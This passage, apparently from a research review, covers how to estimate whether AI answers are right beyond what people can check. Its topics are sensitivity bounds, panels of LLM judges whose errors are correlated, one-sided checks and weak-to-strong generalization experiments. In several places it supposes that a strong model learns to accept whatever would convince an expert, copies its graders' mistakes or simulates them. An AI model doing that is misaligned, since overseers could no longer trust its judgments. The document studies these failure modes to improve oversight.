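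These ranges are narrow because the assumption is strong. They get narrower as the easy cases become more regular, even in world B.

Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, use the steepness of the observed curve only as a benchmark and report results for a grid of values around it. In simulations where the true value was known, their 95% intervals contained it at least 95% of the time in every setting they report. Intervals from the standard method, which extrapolates a fitted model, contained it between 60% and 98% of the time, and larger samples did not steadily improve this coverage.

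They then deliberately set L too low. At half the correct value, the intervals still contained the truth 97% of the time. At a quarter of it, coverage fell to 93%, and four of the six simulated designs were below 95%. A moderate underestimate of L therefore did little harm in these simulations. This tolerance would not help in world B, where accuracy jumps at the boundary and no finite L is large enough.

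The best reply to the objection is to report how large L would have to be to change a decision, instead of choosing a value for L. Khan and colleagues recommend this approach, called a *sensitivity analysis*. In the running example, the lower end of the range is 0.83 − 0.02L for any L between 0.25 and 3.75. A developer who needs 80% of the pool to be right can rely on that if L is at most 1.5, which is six times the slope in the checkable region. The question is then whether accuracy could fall by more than 15 percentage points for every 0.1 of difficulty, and people who know how the model fails may be able to help answer it.

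Koo and colleagues, for example, studied pesticide exposure and high blood pressure in 259 mothers in California, and asked what would happen if exposure to one class of pesticide, neonicotinoids, fell by up to 20%. The standard method found an effect at every size of reduction. But exposures to different pesticides rise and fall together, so lowering only one creates combinations that nobody in the study had. This was true of a quarter of the combinations after a 5% reduction and nearly half after a 20% reduction. With L near the benchmark, the range included the possibility of no effect for every reduction of 5% or more.

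Even with sensitivity analysis, researchers must agree on a distance between answers, because L has no meaning without one. The running example avoids this problem by giving every answer a difficulty. Real answers are texts, and reversing one sign in a long proof can make it wrong while barely changing the wording, so a distance based on wording would need a very large L. Khan and colleagues also warn that when cases have very many features, most cases are far apart, which makes the bounds loose.

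Rating each answer's difficulty reduces the problem to one dimension, but somebody has to rate the hard answers and decide how far apart they are. Doubling the length of the scale past the boundary would widen the range for L = 1 from 0.81–0.85 to 0.79–0.86, and no trusted label could show which scale was right. Monotonicity is more robust here because it requires only a ranking by difficulty, which stretching the scale doesn't change.

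### Panels of language models

Another way to narrow the range is to use the weak labels, perhaps by asking several models to grade each answer. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies what can be learned from such grades about the share of positive cases (here, right answers). It allows the models' errors to depend on one another in any way, because models share training data and methods.

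Without outside information, the share of right answers can be anything from 0 to 1, because the votes might have the same distribution for right answers as for wrong ones. Assuming that right answers get at least as many votes on average does not help, because the two distributions could still be the same. Chen and colleagues prove that any procedure that always returns an interval, with a guaranteed 95% chance of containing the true share, must return the entire range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

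What does help is *calibration*: measuring the graders' accuracy on cases with trusted labels. Suppose graders accept a share w of all answers, including at least a share a of the right ones and at most a share b of the wrong ones. Then

(w − b)/(1 − b) ≤ share right ≤ w/a,

cut off at 0 and 1. Unlike inverting the noise rates, this needs only limits on a and b, not their exact values.

Chen and colleagues applied these bounds to 1,000 texts, of which experts had judged 65% to be toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the texts. It correctly flagged 79.5% of the toxic texts and correctly left 87.1% of the others unflagged. These figures put the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in the two accuracy rates widened the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Adding two less accurate models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, did not narrow the range. Keeping only the number of votes for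 each text, and not which model each vote came from, would have widened the original range to between 34.8% and 73.1%.

A supervisor cannot calibrate the graders past the boundary, but can assume a limit on how much worse they get there and calculate the range that results. In the running example, the graders accept 80% of the hard answers. If a stays at 0.95 or more, as in the checkable region, and b may rise from 0.2 to as much as 0.5, the share for the pool is between 0.80 and 0.85. If b might be as high as 0.8, the lower end falls back to 0.68. With no limits on a or b, the range is again 0.68 to 0.88, so the panel's labels do not narrow it.

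### Checks that can refute an answer but not confirm it

People can sometimes show that an answer is wrong even when they could never confirm a correct one. A program too complicated for anyone to verify may still crash on a simple input. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this *one-sided verifiability* in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. Their examples include software tests, rules that any valid solution must satisfy, and language models that search a solution for errors.

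Suppose checks like these refute 15% of the hard answers, or 300 of the 2,000. At most 85% of the hard answers are then right, so the share of right answers in the whole pool is at most 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.85. The lower end stays at 0.68, because the checks may have missed errors in the other 1,700 answers.

Each refuted answer has a trusted label, but that label is always "wrong", so these labels do not restore overlap. A researcher who reweighted the 300 refuted answers to represent all 2,000 hard answers would conclude that none was right.

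To raise the lower end, the supervisor needs to know what share of wrong answers the checks catch. If they catch at least half, the 300 refuted answers imply at most 600 wrong ones, and the share for the pool is at least 0.82. If they might catch only 15%, all 2,000 could be wrong. Xu and colleagues measured this share on problems with known answers, and it varied enormously:

- tests supplied with programming problems caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs;
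- rule checks on logic puzzles caught 35% to 56% of wrong solutions;
- language models looking for errors in their own answers to olympiad problems caught 9% to 13%.

With so much variation, it would be risky to carry a catch rate over from easy answers to hard ones.

The upper end is more secure, but only if every refutation is correct. A program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, whereas language models sometimes reject right answers. Xu and colleagues found that about 4% of one model's rejections and 3% of another's were mistaken. In the running example, a 4% error rate would raise the upper end only from 0.85 to about 0.851. But nobody can measure that rate on the hard answers, so an upper end based on a language model's rejections is partly an extrapolation.

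### Averages, single labels and training

These ranges all describe an average. Correcting single labels is harder, because even an exact average doesn't determine whether any particular answer is right. Suppose we knew that exactly 1,450 of the 2,000 hard answers were right, as in world A. The graders accepted 1,600. Since 550 answers are wrong, between 1,050 and 1,450 of the accepted ones must be right, so the accepted labels could be anywhere from 66% to 91% correct.

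This limits how useful a range is for training. In one common method, GRPO, the model produces several answers to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If difficulty is a property of the problem, the smoothness method gives all of those answers the same range. They would then get the same score, so none would be above average and the model would learn nothing from them. A narrower range would not help, because answers of equal difficulty would still share it.

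One response is to *abstain*, or leave the label blank, wherever the range is too wide. Pfister and Bühlmann propose a score that could be used to decide when to abstain. It divides the width of the range at a point by the standard deviation of the ordinary noise in the outcomes, and they advise caution when it exceeds 1. The noise in the running example has a standard deviation of about 0.35. If we apply the score to the Lipschitz ranges, it passes 1 at d = 0.98 with L = 1, and at d = 0.84 with L = 5. A threshold of 1 seems lenient for right-or-wrong labels, since it accepts a range 35 points wide.

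Abstention keeps bad labels out of the training data, but the model can still answer hard questions, and its answers will depend on what it learned from the easy ones.

Another response is to train against the worst case by choosing whatever has the best lower limit. Khan and colleagues describe several methods that do this, including one by Ben-Michael and colleagues for pre-trial risk assessment. Khan and colleagues found that this method's intervals were 40% to 50% wider than their own, which suggests that some of the pessimism is avoidable.

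The rest comes from the principle itself. Suppose a system can choose between an easy answer that is right 70% of the time and a hard one at d = 0.9, where L = 1 gives a range of 65% to 85%. The worst-case rule picks the easy answer because 70% is above 65%, although the midpoint of the hard answer's range is 75%. (For prediction rather than choice, Pfister and Bühlmann prove that under their assumption the midpoint minimises the worst-case squared error.) With no assumption about hard answers, the lower limit for each is zero, and worst-case training would teach a model to avoid hard problems. That may be acceptable where mistakes are very harmful, but it defeats the purpose if developers want a model to do work that people cannot.

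One-sided checks are more useful for training, because they pick out individual answers. Xu and colleagues trained two small language models by making refuted answers less likely, without rewarding the answers that passed. They weakened this adjustment on problems where few of the model's answers passed, and skipped problems where none did. Across five sets of programming, logic and mathematics problems, the share that the smaller model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 46.9% to 52.9%. GRPO, which also rewards answers that pass, reached 48.9%.

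The advantage depended on having many attempts. On one set of programming problems, GRPO raised the smaller model's success rate on a single attempt from 25.0% to 37.2%, while training on refutations alone raised it only to 26.9%. With 512 attempts per problem, refutations alone did better, reaching 67.0% compared with 48.5% for GRPO. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can learn from refutations what to avoid but not what to do instead. The gains were smallest on the olympiad problems, where the checks had missed about nine in ten of the wrong answers.

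## Assumptions about structure that would justify extrapolation

A researcher can replace a range with a single value by defending a strong enough claim about how the uncheckable cases relate to the checkable ones. Such a claim is called an *identifying assumption*. The data do not establish it, but combined with the data it determines a quantity's value or narrows its range. Scientists often rely on such assumptions. Geologists, for example, date ancient rocks by assuming that radioactive decay ran at the same rate before anyone measured it, which physics gives them good reason to believe.

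Five assumptions might justify extrapolating to answers that nobody can check. Each can be tested against trusted labels only up to d = 0.8. Beyond that point, the case for an assumption depends on whether the reason people can't check the answers would also make the assumption false.

### A formula for the curve

The simplest of the five is a *functional form*, a family of curves assumed to include the true one. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) measures how well a family supports extrapolation by how far apart two of its curves can be at a given distance outside the data if they agree everywhere within it. This gap is zero for straight lines, because two points determine a line, but it has no limit for curves that are only required to keep rising or keep falling, unless the outcome itself is bounded.

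Trusted labels can rule out a straight line if the share of right answers bends somewhere below d = 0.8. If it doesn't bend there, a cautious researcher might still prefer a more flexible family of curves that includes the line, but the predictions would be less precise. Suppose experts check 800 random answers from the checkable region. At d = 1, the prediction has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points for a fitted line, 8.7 for a quadratic and 22 for a cubic. To get a useful estimate, the researcher has to commit to a simple family, and the labels can't show that this family is right above d = 0.8.

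There is also reason to expect a bend at the boundary, because developers often train models on labels from people. Such a model gets reliable feedback only up to the difficulty where people can no longer check answers, so its accuracy could fall slowly up to d = 0.8 and quickly afterwards.

An *additive* model may help when a combination of features makes a case impossible to check. Suppose experts can check short proofs on advanced topics and long proofs on elementary ones, but not long proofs on advanced topics. They find that 95% of short elementary proofs are right, 85% of long elementary ones and 80% of short advanced ones. If greater length lowers this share by 10 percentage points whatever the topic, 70% of long advanced proofs are right. The model can give estimates for new combinations of lengths and topics that experts have checked separately, but not for proofs longer than any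 they have checked.

If the proofs that experts can check span several lengths and topics, experts can test whether length reduces the model's performance equally across those topics. But long proofs on advanced topics may be uncheckable because length and depth each make the other harder for a human reader to handle. If the same is true for the model, additivity fails for exactly the proofs that nobody can check.

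### Noise that reaches past the boundary

Engression, the method that Shen and Meinshausen propose, needs a less restrictive family of curves but makes a stronger assumption about noise. Most regression models add the noise after the function:

Y = g(X) + η.

Engression uses a model that adds it before:

Y = g(X + η).

In the first model, every observation is the value of g at a point inside the data, plus noise. In the second, an observation recorded at the boundary may reflect the value of g beyond it. Suppose each answer gets a quality score from 0 to 100, and its recorded difficulty is wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. Some answers recorded at d = 0.8 then have a real difficulty of 0.9, and their scores show how good the model's answers are at that level.

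Researchers have to fit the whole distribution of scores at each difficulty to use this information, because the average does not contain it. Engression trains a neural network that takes x and a random number and produces a simulated outcome. The training loss is the average distance between simulated and real outcomes, minus half the average distance between two simulated outcomes for the same x. The second term stops the network from producing the same value every time.

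Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, engression recovers g exactly up to x_max + η_max, where x_max is the edge of the data and η_max is the largest possible noise. Their conditions are:

- the noise is independent of X, symmetric, and never larger than η_max in either direction;
- the data cover every value of X up to x_max;
- g is smooth and either always rises or always falls, at least within η_max of the boundary;
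- the outcome really does have this form (an extra term proportional to X is allowed), and g is curved.

In the example, the curve is known up to d = 0.9, which covers half of the uncheckable region. Larger noise would extend this range, and unbounded noise would in principle extend it indefinitely.

*Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to actions that nobody has tried. In its model, an action has a linear effect on an intermediate quantity, with added noise, and the outcome can depend on that quantity through a curve of any shape. If the noise can take any value, every value of the intermediate quantity can appear in the data, and researchers can work out the average outcome of an untried action. Very large noise is rare, though, so data that would otherwise be absent may still be too scarce in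 practice.

Engression did well when Shen and Meinshausen tested it on real data. They took 59 prediction tasks from fields such as climate science and biology, and split each one by the value of the predictor so that every test case lay outside the training data. Engression's squared error was more than 30% above that of the best method in 12% of the 590 such splits, compared with 34% for linear regression and 41% for a neural network trained in the usual way.

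Researchers can partly check the noise assumption in the observed data, because noise added before the function makes outcomes more spread out where the curve is steep. If the assumption is false, engression may still return a confident answer. In a quadratic example from Shen and Meinshausen, the data cover only two values of X and the noise is added after the function, so engression converges to the straight line through the two averages. They consider this a useful fallback, but it is ordinary linear extrapolation without the guarantee.

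Engression has two serious limits for graded answers. If labels are only "right" or "wrong", the share of right answers at each difficulty already describes the whole distribution, so there is nothing more to fit and worlds A and B still look the same. Scores avoid that problem, but the noise may not reach past the boundary. If an answer's real difficulty decides whether people can check it, answers recorded at 0.8 but really at 0.9 have no trusted scores, and the experts see only the noise that makes answers easier. Engression is better suited to boundaries set by a budget or by a rule based on recorded difficulty.

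### Noise rates that stay the same

None of these methods uses the weak labels on the hard answers. Inverting the noise rates does, and it applies to every answer that has a weak label, however difficult. But it assumes that a, the rate at which graders accept right answers, and b, the rate at which they accept wrong ones, are each the same on both sides of the boundary. In the running example, it gave 0.84 for the pool.

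*InstanT* explicitly assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution and so share one noise process. The method trains a model on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones, which the model labels itself. It uses the cases with known answers to estimate how often the model's labels are wrong. The assumption is reasonable if someone chose the labelled cases at random, but not if they were labelled because they were easy.

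Experts can measure a and b at every difficulty up to 0.8 and see whether they change. Suppose that b averages 20% but rises to 30% at the boundary, while a stays at 95%. Using the boundary rates instead of the averages lowers the estimated share of right answers in the uncheckable region from 80% to 77%. If b keeps rising at the same pace beyond the boundary, the estimate is about 76%. But this last estimate assumes a functional form for b, which has the same problems as assuming one for accuracy.

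Some evidence suggests that error rates differ between kinds of case even when the grader is fairly capable. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) describes a method that estimates error rates separately for each cluster of cases. With labels from GPT-5.4 mini, the method beat a rival method in eight of ten comparisons, but only four of the margins were larger than the rival's variation between runs.

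Ignoring these changes can make a model look either better or worse than it is. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models as judges that marked other models' multiple-choice answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they shared, and underrated more accurate models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong.

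Suppose a judge of this kind is right on 90% of easy questions, whether or not the model it is grading is right. It then accepts 90% of right answers. If the judge and the model choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, it accepts 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of wrong answers. On hard questions the judge is right only half the time, so a falls to 50% and b rises to 30%. If 70% of the model's hard answers are right, the judge accepts 44% of them. Applying the rates from the easy questions gives

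(0.44 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.06) = 0.45,

which is 25 points too low.

The assumption that a and b stay the same is least plausible just past the boundary of what people can check. Right and wrong answers look alike to people there, so their a and b have moved close together. If ordinary graders still accepted 95% of right answers and only 20% of wrong ones, and their errors were independent, asking enough of them would show whether almost any answer was right, and the region would be checkable. Stable rates are more plausible when the weak grader is a model whose abilities don't end where people's do, but then the argument depends on that model's knowledge.

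### Expansion: hard cases with easy neighbours

When the weak labels come from a model, it may be wrong to treat the errors as noise. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan point out that such a model simply gets some inputs right and others wrong. Their theory depends on whether inputs with wrong or missing labels have enough neighbours with correct labels, and it doesn't use noise rates.

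The setting is *weak-to-strong generalization*, the effect that Burns and colleagues tested, in which a student model outperforms the weaker teacher that labelled its training data. The teacher labels a covered set S and leaves an uncovered set T blank. Each case x has a set of neighbours N(x), such as paraphrases of a text. The student is *robust* at x if it gives x and all its neighbours the same label. A set B has *(c, q)-expansion* to a set A if, for every subset U of B,

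P(U | B) > q implies P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B).

If any group makes up more than a share q of B, its neighbours' share of A is more than c times the group's share of B.

The theorem about uncovered cases considers one true label at a time. Among the cases with that label, let

- α be the share of covered cases that the teacher gets wrong, which must be below one half;
- w be the share of covered cases on which the student disagrees with the teacher;
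- ρ be the share of uncovered cases at which the student is not robust.

Suppose that the sets of mistakes a robust student could make in T expand to the cases the teacher got right, and that the sets of correct answers it could give there expand to the cases the teacher got wrong. If w + ρ is also less than c(1 − q − α), then the student's true error rate on T is at most

(1 + α/(1 − 2α)) × ρ + max(q, (w − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))).

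A short calculation shows where the last term comes from. Suppose the student is robust everywhere and is wrong on a share m of the uncovered cases. The neighbours of those mistakes include at least cm of the cases that the teacher got right. The student gives them the same wrong label, so it disagrees with the teacher there. In the same way, it is right on at least c(1 − m) of the cases that the teacher got wrong, and disagrees there too. Altogether,

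w ≥ (1 − α)cm + αc(1 − m) = c(α + (1 − 2α)m),

and solving for m gives the bound. The student's hidden mistakes on T therefore show up as disagreements with the teacher on S, which developers can count.

For example, suppose the teacher is wrong on 20% of covered cases, a fully robust student disagrees with it on 25%, and q is 5%. If c = 0.8, the student is wrong on at most (0.25 − 0.16) / (0.8 × 0.6), or about 19%, of the uncovered cases. If c = 0.5, the limit rises to 50%, which is no better than guessing between two labels. If c = 0.3, the side condition fails and the theorem gives no limit.

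A companion theorem shows how a student can correct the teacher's mistakes on S. Under similar conditions, a robust student's true error rate on S is at most w + α(1 − 1.5c). With α = 20%, w = 10% and c = 0.6, the bound is 12%, compared with the teacher's error rate of 20%. The conditions rule out a student flexible enough to copy all of the teacher's labels, because such a student could learn every mistake.

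Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their teacher labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise left it unlabeled. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model's representation of the text. On negative reviews, the teacher's error rate was 11%, the theory's upper limit for the student was 5%, and the student's worst error rate in five runs was 4%. On positive reviews, where expansion was weaker, the teacher's error rate was 33%, the limit was 37%, and the student's error rate was 35%. As the theory had suggested, there was no correction. On the positive reviews that the teacher had left unlabeled, the student's worst error rate was 29% and the limit was 33%.

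In the running example, the covered cases are the checkable answers, and their labels are correct. The same reasoning then gives a simpler limit on the share of mistakes on hard answers, which is the larger of w/c and q. If a student is wrong on 2% of the checkable answers, it is wrong on at most 4% of the hard ones when c = 0.5, but the limit is 40% when c = 0.05.

Nobody can measure c in that case. Lang and colleagues could estimate it because they knew the true labels of the uncovered reviews, and even then they used a heuristic search for the group with the fewest neighbours. Developers can measure robustness past the boundary by checking whether a student gives paraphrases of a hard answer the same label, but a student can be consistently wrong.

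Expansion could easily fail at the limit of human checking. For example, if nobody can check a proof, usually nobody can check a paraphrase of it either. If all the neighbours of hard cases are hard, c is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

### Cases with both an easy and a hard pattern

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) suggest in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* that cases containing both easy and hard patterns might connect easy cases to hard ones. They suppose that a case can contain an easy pattern, which both the weak and strong models can use, a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use, or both. The weak model makes few errors where the easy pattern is present and many more where only the hard one is. It therefore labels most cases with both patterns correctly, and the strong model can learn the hard pattern from them. The strong model can then apply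 that pattern where the easy one is missing.

For example, some long proofs end in a number that a computer can confirm. The confirmed number is the easy pattern, and sound reasoning is the hard one. A student that learns to recognise sound reasoning from these proofs could then judge proofs that don't end in such a number.

Shin and colleagues adapt the expansion theorem to this situation and conclude that success depends on the number of overlapping cases, because labels on the purely hard cases are too unreliable to learn from. In their simulation, a student that saw very few overlapping cases struggled with the hard pattern and sometimes got worse at the easy one. As they added more overlapping cases, its accuracy rose sharply until it approached that of a strong model trained on true labels. They therefore advise developers to look for data sources with many overlapping cases.

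Experts can confirm that such cases exist below the boundary, but not that the student learned the hard pattern from them. In the film review example, Lang and colleagues note that a student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then match every label the teacher gave and learn nothing about the other reviews. The hard pattern might also change at the boundary, if the proofs that nobody can check depend on kinds of reasoning that never appear in the proofs people can check.

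### Raters whose errors are independent

Three graders with independent errors are enough to recover the share of right answers without trusted labels, as the noise equations showed. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model also assumes independent errors but lets each grader have its own error rates.

Suppose that half of the answers are right, and that three graders each judge a share s of the right answers correctly and the same share of the wrong ones. Two graders agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, which happens on a share s² + (1 − s)² of the answers. If they agree 82% of the time, s is either 0.9 or 0.1, so graders who do better than chance must be 90% accurate.

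Now suppose that all three graders share one misconception, which gives the right verdict half the time. Each follows it in 90% of cases and slips in the other 10%, independently of the others. They still agree 82% of the time, but their accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

If the misconception also makes half of the answers look correct, every pattern of votes is exactly as common as before, so no analysis of the votes can distinguish the two situations.

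Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, weaken the assumption by allowing raters to share sources of error, as long as observed features of the text, such as its estimated difficulty, account for them. They also suggest using models from different families and varying the prompts. With more than three raters, researchers can test the assumption by checking whether the pattern of votes fits it. This test would detect two raters who copy each other, but not a misconception that all the raters share.

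Trusted labels can reveal when labelers make the same errors, but only on the cases that have trusted labels, and errors may well become more alike beyond those cases. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that independence essentially requires human coders to err through inattention, not because the content leads them to the same misreading. Many errors on easy answers may be slips, but people are more likely to fall for the same convincing argument when nobody fully understands the answer.

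Language models make many of the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate pairs of models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, which suggests that better graders will not be more independent.

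Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much this reduces the value of a panel. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth about 2.2 judges. With the same correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of the questions, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

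Kohli also found that the difficulty of the questions, measured by how much people disagreed about them, explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. Adjusting for difficulty alone would therefore not have restored independence, though richer features might do better. Combining the votes with the Dawid–Skene model, or weighting the judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap.

Other tests had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98% of the questions, at least one model was right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, but that comparison covered only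 46 questions.

Wrongly assuming that judges are independent can reverse the chosen label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example in which two of three judges share much of their training data. A method that uses each judge's exact error rates but treats the three votes as independent chooses the opposite label from one that accounts for the dependence between those two judges.

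### Small steps

*Gradual self-training* extends labels into the uncheckable region in small steps. Developers train a model on trusted labels up to d = 0.8 and have it label the answers between 0.8 and 0.82. They retrain it on those labels, have it label the next band, and continue until they reach d = 1. This assumes that neighbouring bands are similar enough for a model trained on one to label the next. If so, the method can label any case that a chain of intermediate cases connects to the checkable region.

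Errors can spread along the same chain. A simple model of this is

error in the next band = β × error in this band + s,

where s is the new error that each step adds and β is the share of the old errors that survives retraining. If β is above 1, retraining makes them worse. Suppose the model starts with an error rate of 2% and each step adds 1%. After ten steps the error rate is 12% if β = 1, but 38% if β = 1.2 and under 5% if β = 0.8.

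Smaller steps do not necessarily help. If developers take 20 steps that each add 0.5%, the final error rate is about 2.5% when β = 0.8 and still 12% when β = 1. When β = 1.2, the formula exceeds 100%, so it gives no useful limit. More steps mean more rounds of retraining, which helps only if retraining removes errors. Expansion is one possible reason it would.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried a two-step version. First, a small model answered each mathematics question ten times, and they trained a larger model only on the questions that the small model answered consistently. The larger model then answered the remaining questions, and they trained the original large model again on its consistent answers together with those of the small model. On the harder of two benchmarks, accuracy was 18.2% after training on all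 of the small model's answers, about 34% after the first step and 35.2% after the second. Most of the gain therefore came before the larger model had labelled any questions.

Keeping only consistent answers removes many errors, but not those that a model makes every time. It also removes difficult questions. As Shi and colleagues made the filter stricter, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. A strict filter could therefore leave gaps in the chain where the cases become hard.

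Developers can rehearse the procedure below the boundary. They could start with labels up to d = 0.4, proceed in small steps to 0.8, and use the trusted labels there to estimate β and s, though both might be larger past the boundary. If there is a sudden change at d = 0.8, as in world B, the model may label the first band wrongly and then train on its own mistakes. Each later band would still look consistent with the one before.

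### How the assumptions compare

Agreement between estimates based on two of these assumptions is reassuring only if the same problem would not distort both. Suppose many wrong answers past the boundary look right to both people and models. Three of the five assumptions then fail together, because graders accept more wrong answers, their errors coincide, and self-training passes the mistakes from one band to the next.

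| Assumption | What it identifies | What trusted labels can test | How it could fail at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional form | A straight line reaches any distance, an additive model reaches new combinations of familiar features, and engression reaches as far as the noise does | The shape of the curve and the spread of outcomes below the boundary | The model had reliable feedback only on answers people could check, or people cannot check the cases that noise pushes past the boundary |
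| Stable noise rates | The share of right answers wherever there are weak labels | Whether a and b change with difficulty below the boundary | Right and wrong answers start to look alike to graders |
| Expansion | A limit on the student's errors on cases with enough covered neighbours | Expansion and robustness among checkable cases | Hard cases have only hard neighbours, or the student learns only the easy pattern |
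| Independent raters | Each rater's accuracy and the share of right answers, from three or more raters | Whether errors coincide on checkable cases | Slips give way to shared misconceptions |
| Small steps | Labels for any case that a chain of similar cases connects to the checkable region | How errors grow in a rehearsal below the boundary | A sudden change makes the first new labels wrong, and later steps copy them |

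## Relying on what the stronger model already knows

These five assumptions are all ways to get more out of labels from people or weaker models. A stronger model may add information of its own. Before developers train a language model on any labels, they *pretrain* it to predict a vast amount of text. In doing so, it may learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, even on problems that people cannot check.

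Burns and colleagues make the best-known case for relying on what the stronger model already knows. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked. Trusted labels would then only have to show the model that people want it to report this property, rather than teach it what good code is, and a few easy examples might be enough. In their experiments, the largest models did about as well on many tasks with five labelled examples in the prompt as they did after training on a whole labelled dataset. Five examples are too few to teach a new skill, so most of the skill must have come from pretraining.

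The argument assumes that training selects the true rule from the many that fit the labels on easy answers. Those rules include accepting whatever is right and accepting whatever would convince an expert.

In the running example, suppose developers train a strong model on the trusted labels, and it then accepts 1,450 of the 2,000 hard answers, which is the number of right answers in world A. World B is still possible, because the 1,450 could all be plausible mistakes that the model accepts, as people do. The model's verdict is one more recorded feature of each answer, and the two-worlds argument applies to any such feature. But pretraining, unlike the labels, gives us a reason to expect this feature to track whether an answer is right.

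### Weak labels on hard cases, or none

The research group EleutherAI compares a model's tendency to settle on one rule over another to a Bayesian prior. Suppose a model starts out favouring the true rule by 1,000 to 1 over a rule that copies the graders. Correct labels on easy answers fit both rules equally well, so adding more of these labels leaves the odds at 1,000 to 1.

Weak labels on hard answers shift the odds towards copying. Say the graders are wrong about two hard answers in every ten. The copying rule predicts all ten labels exactly. The true rule, with an allowance for 20% random errors, gives them a probability of

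0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067,

so the ten labels favour copying by 149 to 1. The true rule is still ahead by about 7 to 1. After twenty labels it is behind by 22 to 1.

This calculation shows how two research settings differ, although neural networks do not literally perform it. In weak-to-strong generalization, the hard cases have weak labels, which contain some information about the truth but also push the model towards the graders' mistakes. In *easy-to-hard generalization*, the easy cases have correct labels and the hard cases have none, so no wrong labels push the model towards mistakes on the hard cases. Success then depends entirely on which rule the model initially favoured.

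### Strong students with weak teachers

To measure what happens in the first setting, Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor. Their experiment, which they ran at OpenAI in 2023 on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model (the student) on the small model's labels.
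3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could have done.

They call the accuracy in the third step the ceiling, and define the *performance gap recovered* (PGR) as

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 12/30, or 40%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including the mistakes, would score zero.

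The results varied a lot by task. On 22 language datasets, students almost always beat their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was about 25%. Rewarding the student during training for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the weak label, raised it to nearly 80%.

In chess puzzles, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were similar in size. Larger students recovered less of the gap with a given supervisor, though training a series of models of increasing size helped.

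The third task was to predict which of several ChatGPT responses people preferred. It is the closest of the three to what developers need, because they use such predictions to train assistants. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, raised that share by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

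Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 points, but finding the peak requires true labels.

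EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on labels from a model with half a billion parameters. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. Rewarding confidence helped on 16 of the 21, which could be chance, and none of the other changes they tried helped consistently. One was to relabel the training data with the student and then train a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. EleutherAI expects that many rounds of this would lead to whichever rule is most natural for the model, even if it is unrelated to the task.

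Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment may make the problem look too easy. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. They may then copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than a small model's, and might learn to simulate their human graders.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" points out that people wrote GPT-4's pretraining data, which probably includes questions much like those in the tests, along with good answers. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, so knowledge at that level may be harder to bring out. As a partial check, the paper used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a newer vision model that had learned only from unlabelled images. The newer model became much more accurate than AlexNet. Weak labels can therefore bring out abilities that a model didn't get from human labels, but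 this experiment didn't test superhuman knowledge, since people can easily check what is in a photograph.

### Correct labels on easy cases only

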